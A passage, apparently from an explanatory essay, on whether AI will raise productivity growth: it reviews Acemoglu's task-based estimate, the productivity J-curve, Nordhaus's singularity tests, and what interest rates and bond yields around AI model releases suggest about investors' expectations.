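| φ: share of those tasks worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision, for which firms had to pay to build their own systems | Out of date for language models, which firms can rent |
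| L: labour's share of costs in those tasks | 53.5% | Industry accounts | No clear reason to change it |
| π: saving in labour costs on each task | 27% | Two trials of early chatbots, in writing and customer support | Later trials range from a 19% slowdown to savings of over 50% |

The first two inputs imply that AI affects 4.6% of tasks (0.199 × 0.23). The other two imply an average cost saving of 14.4% (0.535 × 0.27). Multiplying the two results gives a rise in TFP of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate because later tasks will be harder for AI than those in the trials. In June 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gave Acemoglu's estimate as roughly 0.55%.

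Later events have most clearly outdated the second input, the share of exposed tasks that firms find worthwhile to automate. If that share is half and the other inputs stay the same, the gain is 0.199 × 0.5 × 0.144, or about 1.4% over ten years. That is twice Acemoglu's figure but only 0.14% a year. Even automating every exposed task would add less than 3% over the decade. To add one percentage point a year, AI would have to cut labour costs by about 39% on half of all tasks in the economy.

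Other economists have reached much higher figures with the same formula. In 2024 Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got between 0.07 and 1.24 points a year, depending on the studies they used for inputs. Anthropic estimated that AI could add 1.8 points a year to labour productivity growth, relying on Claude's judgements of the time it had saved users. *AI Economics* gives a range of 0.7 to 1.2 points after adjustments. These estimates come from a company that sells AI, and people's estimates of the time it saves them have been badly wrong before.

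Imas also describes a survey of nearly 750 finance chiefs, whose answers implied that AI had raised labour productivity in 2025 by about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services and 0.8% in finance and high-skill services. They expected these effects to roughly double in 2026. If they are right, AI has raised productivity more in two years than Acemoglu expected it to in ten. But the gains they perceived were much larger than those implied by their firms' revenue.

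*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the formula also ignores AI's effect on research, and argues that productivity growth could double if more fields made discoveries by using large amounts of computing power. Cheaper tasks raise output once, while faster research can keep raising its growth rate. Acemoglu's number is therefore a reasonable estimate for AI that helps people do their existing work more cheaply, but it is of little use for AI that invents new products, for which there is so far no reliable economy-wide measure.

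### Why the gains might come late

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The historian Paul David replied in 1990 with the example of the electric motor. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and about half by 1920. The large productivity gains came only after that, as owners rearranged their factories. Computers later seemed to follow the same pattern, as American productivity growth rose to about 3% a year between 1995 and 2004.

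Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why official statistics can first understate a new technology's effect and later overstate it, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 workers produces 100 units a year, then moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units and measured productivity drops by 10%, though the ten workers are building something valuable that the accounts leave out. When they finish, all 100 workers return to production and make 115 units a year. Measured productivity is then 28% above its low point, but the firm is only 15% more productive than at the start.

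The three economists estimate that counting unmeasured investment related to computers and software would put American TFP 15.9% above the official level. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that the country was moving from the investment phase of AI into a "harvest phase", though he wanted several more periods of strong growth before calling it a trend (Fortune, 2026). Growth of 2.1% over the latest year is compatible with a harvest phase but isn't the acceleration needed to confirm it.

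Factories took 40 years to adapt to electricity, so weak growth now is compatible with AI having similar effects over several decades. But that lag doesn't explain weak growth if AI is expected to transform the economy by 2030. Even the slower forecast needs a limit on how long a lag can explain weak growth, because otherwise no evidence could count against it.

The J-curve can be tested on individual firms before the national figures are conclusive. If it is right, firms that adopted AI early should be spending heavily on training and reorganisation now, and within a few years they should be more productive than similar firms that adopted late. In software, where agents are already common, this advantage should be visible by about 2028. For the whole economy, a fair deadline would be the mid-2030s, about five years after half of firms will be using AI if the present trend continues. If productivity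 growth were then back at 1.5% and early adopters had no advantage, it would be hard to believe that a transformation was under way but not yet visible in the statistics.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus, another Nobel-winning economist, asked in a 2021 paper whether the economy was approaching a singularity, by which he meant growth that keeps accelerating. In his model, the answer depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs. If they can do so easily, firms spend an increasing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, and growth speeds up. Otherwise, the inputs that remain scarce limit growth, however cheap computing becomes.

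Nordhaus turned this into seven tests. An approaching singularity should, for example, make productivity growth accelerate, raise capital's share of income and increase the share of computers and software in all capital. In the data he had, five tests went against a singularity. The measures in the other two were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that a singularity would be about a century away.

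By late 2026 some of these signs were stronger. Capital's share of American income was at a record, and surging spending on data centres must be raising computing's share of total capital. But productivity growth was not accelerating. In Nordhaus's model wage growth should also accelerate, because each worker has more and more capital to work with, yet American workers' real hourly pay rose by only 1.0% over the latest year.

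Chow and colleagues point out that Nordhaus tested one set of assumptions among many. The tests would also detect a transformation too late if it began inside AI laboratories, since a company could automate its own research long before the national accounts changed.

### What interest rates imply about investors' expectations

Interest rates could change earlier, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Leaving out the risk of extinction, the formula given earlier becomes

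r = ρ + γg.

If impatience (ρ) is 1% and the preference for steady spending (γ) is 1, expected growth of 2% a year implies a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% implies 11%.

Ten-year US government bonds that protect investors against inflation paid about 2% at the end of 2025. On these assumptions, investors were not expecting growth to average anything close to 10% over the decade. They were also not expecting 10% growth to start late in the decade. If growth were 2% for seven years and 10% for the last three, it would average 4.4%, and the ten-year rate should be about 5.4%.

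A small chance of rapid growth would be much harder to see. "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?" (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) notes that many estimates of America's long-run real interest rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In the simple formula, the rate would rise by that much if investors who had been certain of 2% growth came to see a one-in-eight chance of 10% growth instead.

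Christensen and Rudebusch tested whether news about AI explained the rise in interest rates. They took four daily estimates of the interest rate that investors expected five to ten years ahead, and added up the changes in the three days around each major AI release. If AI news had pushed rates up, most of the rise should have come on those days. Instead, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government borrowing accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and central bank meetings for none of it. They call the rise a puzzle and acknowledge that a short sample or badly chosen dates could have hidden its cause.

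The formula is also uncertain. Economists' estimates of γ run from about 0.5 to 5, so expected growth of 10% could imply a real rate from 6% to 51%. Using ten-year forecasts from 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher real interest rates. But none of those countries expected growth as high as in the boldest AI scenarios, so the pattern may not hold for growth that fast.

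### Bond yields around model releases

In the July 2026 revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields, the interest rates investors earn on long-term bonds, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

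Markets react to many things, so Andrews and Farboodi checked whether the falls could be due to chance. One test compared the real dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. For the 15 trading days on either side of a release, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after allowing for the many kinds of bond they had examined. In a second test, the figure was 8%. With 30 days on either side, neither test gave a statistically significant result.

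They also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus afterwards expected general AI earlier or later than before. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected it earlier. This makes it more likely that investors were reacting to AI, but Chow and colleagues' argument implies that good news about growth should cause a rise.

If the simple theory is right, the average release lowered either investors' expectations of annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. Both interpretations are hard to accept for the whole period. Thirty such releases would have lowered expected annual growth by a total of about 1.5 percentage points, unless other news cancelled the effect.

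Economists have offered several explanations for why bond yields might fall even though investors expect AI to raise growth. One is that AI's gains go mainly to wealthy people, who save much of what they earn, which pushes up the price of safe bonds and lowers their yields. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their makers can run, but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. That would fit this explanation if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely.

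*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an essay written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, suggests that AI makes the US government a safer borrower, because faster growth raises tax revenue a lot but hardly changes spending on pensions and healthcare in the short run. According to official rules of thumb, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue and saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending. The essay estimates that 0.1 points of extra growth would lower bond yields by about 0.7 points. The 0.066-point fall it found in the three days around 17 releases would then mean that each release raised expected growth by about 0.01 points.

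The same fall in yields can therefore mean that investors expect slower growth, faster growth or greater inequality. The fall is reasonable evidence that they pay attention to AI, but not that they expect a transformation.

### Can markets be trusted on this question?

Theory doesn't settle which way interest rates should move. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) modelled a world in which AI takes over paid work and the income goes to whoever is already rich when it arrives. In that model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16% before AI takes over any work. In his later model, described earlier, the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. According to Blockworks, Maresca says the two papers mark the limits of what is theoretically possible.

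Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that interest rates also depend on the form growth takes. If AI only gave people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar would matter less to them in the future, and they would save less now. But if it brought new things worth paying for, such as a treatment that added 20 healthy years of life, people might save more to afford them, and interest rates might stay low before a transformation. This objection doesn't apply to extinction, since nobody could spend their savings afterward.

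Share prices are also hard to interpret. Faster growth would raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and the fear of extinction would lower share prices further. Unjustified optimism can also raise interest rates. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes a model in which overconfident investors push up share prices, firms invest more and real interest rates rise. If investors stay confident long enough, the added capital leaves the economy richer even after prices fall.

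Investors may be wrong. In their original essay, Chow and colleagues said that low long-term interest rates meant either that transformative AI was decades away or that markets were badly underestimating it. Someone who believed the second could borrow cheaply for 30 years or bet against long-term bonds. Either strategy would pay off only once other investors changed their minds, and would be worthless if AI killed everyone first. People in Silicon Valley who expect explosive growth can more easily buy shares in AI companies, so their views may have little effect on bonds. In an interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect their expectations (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).
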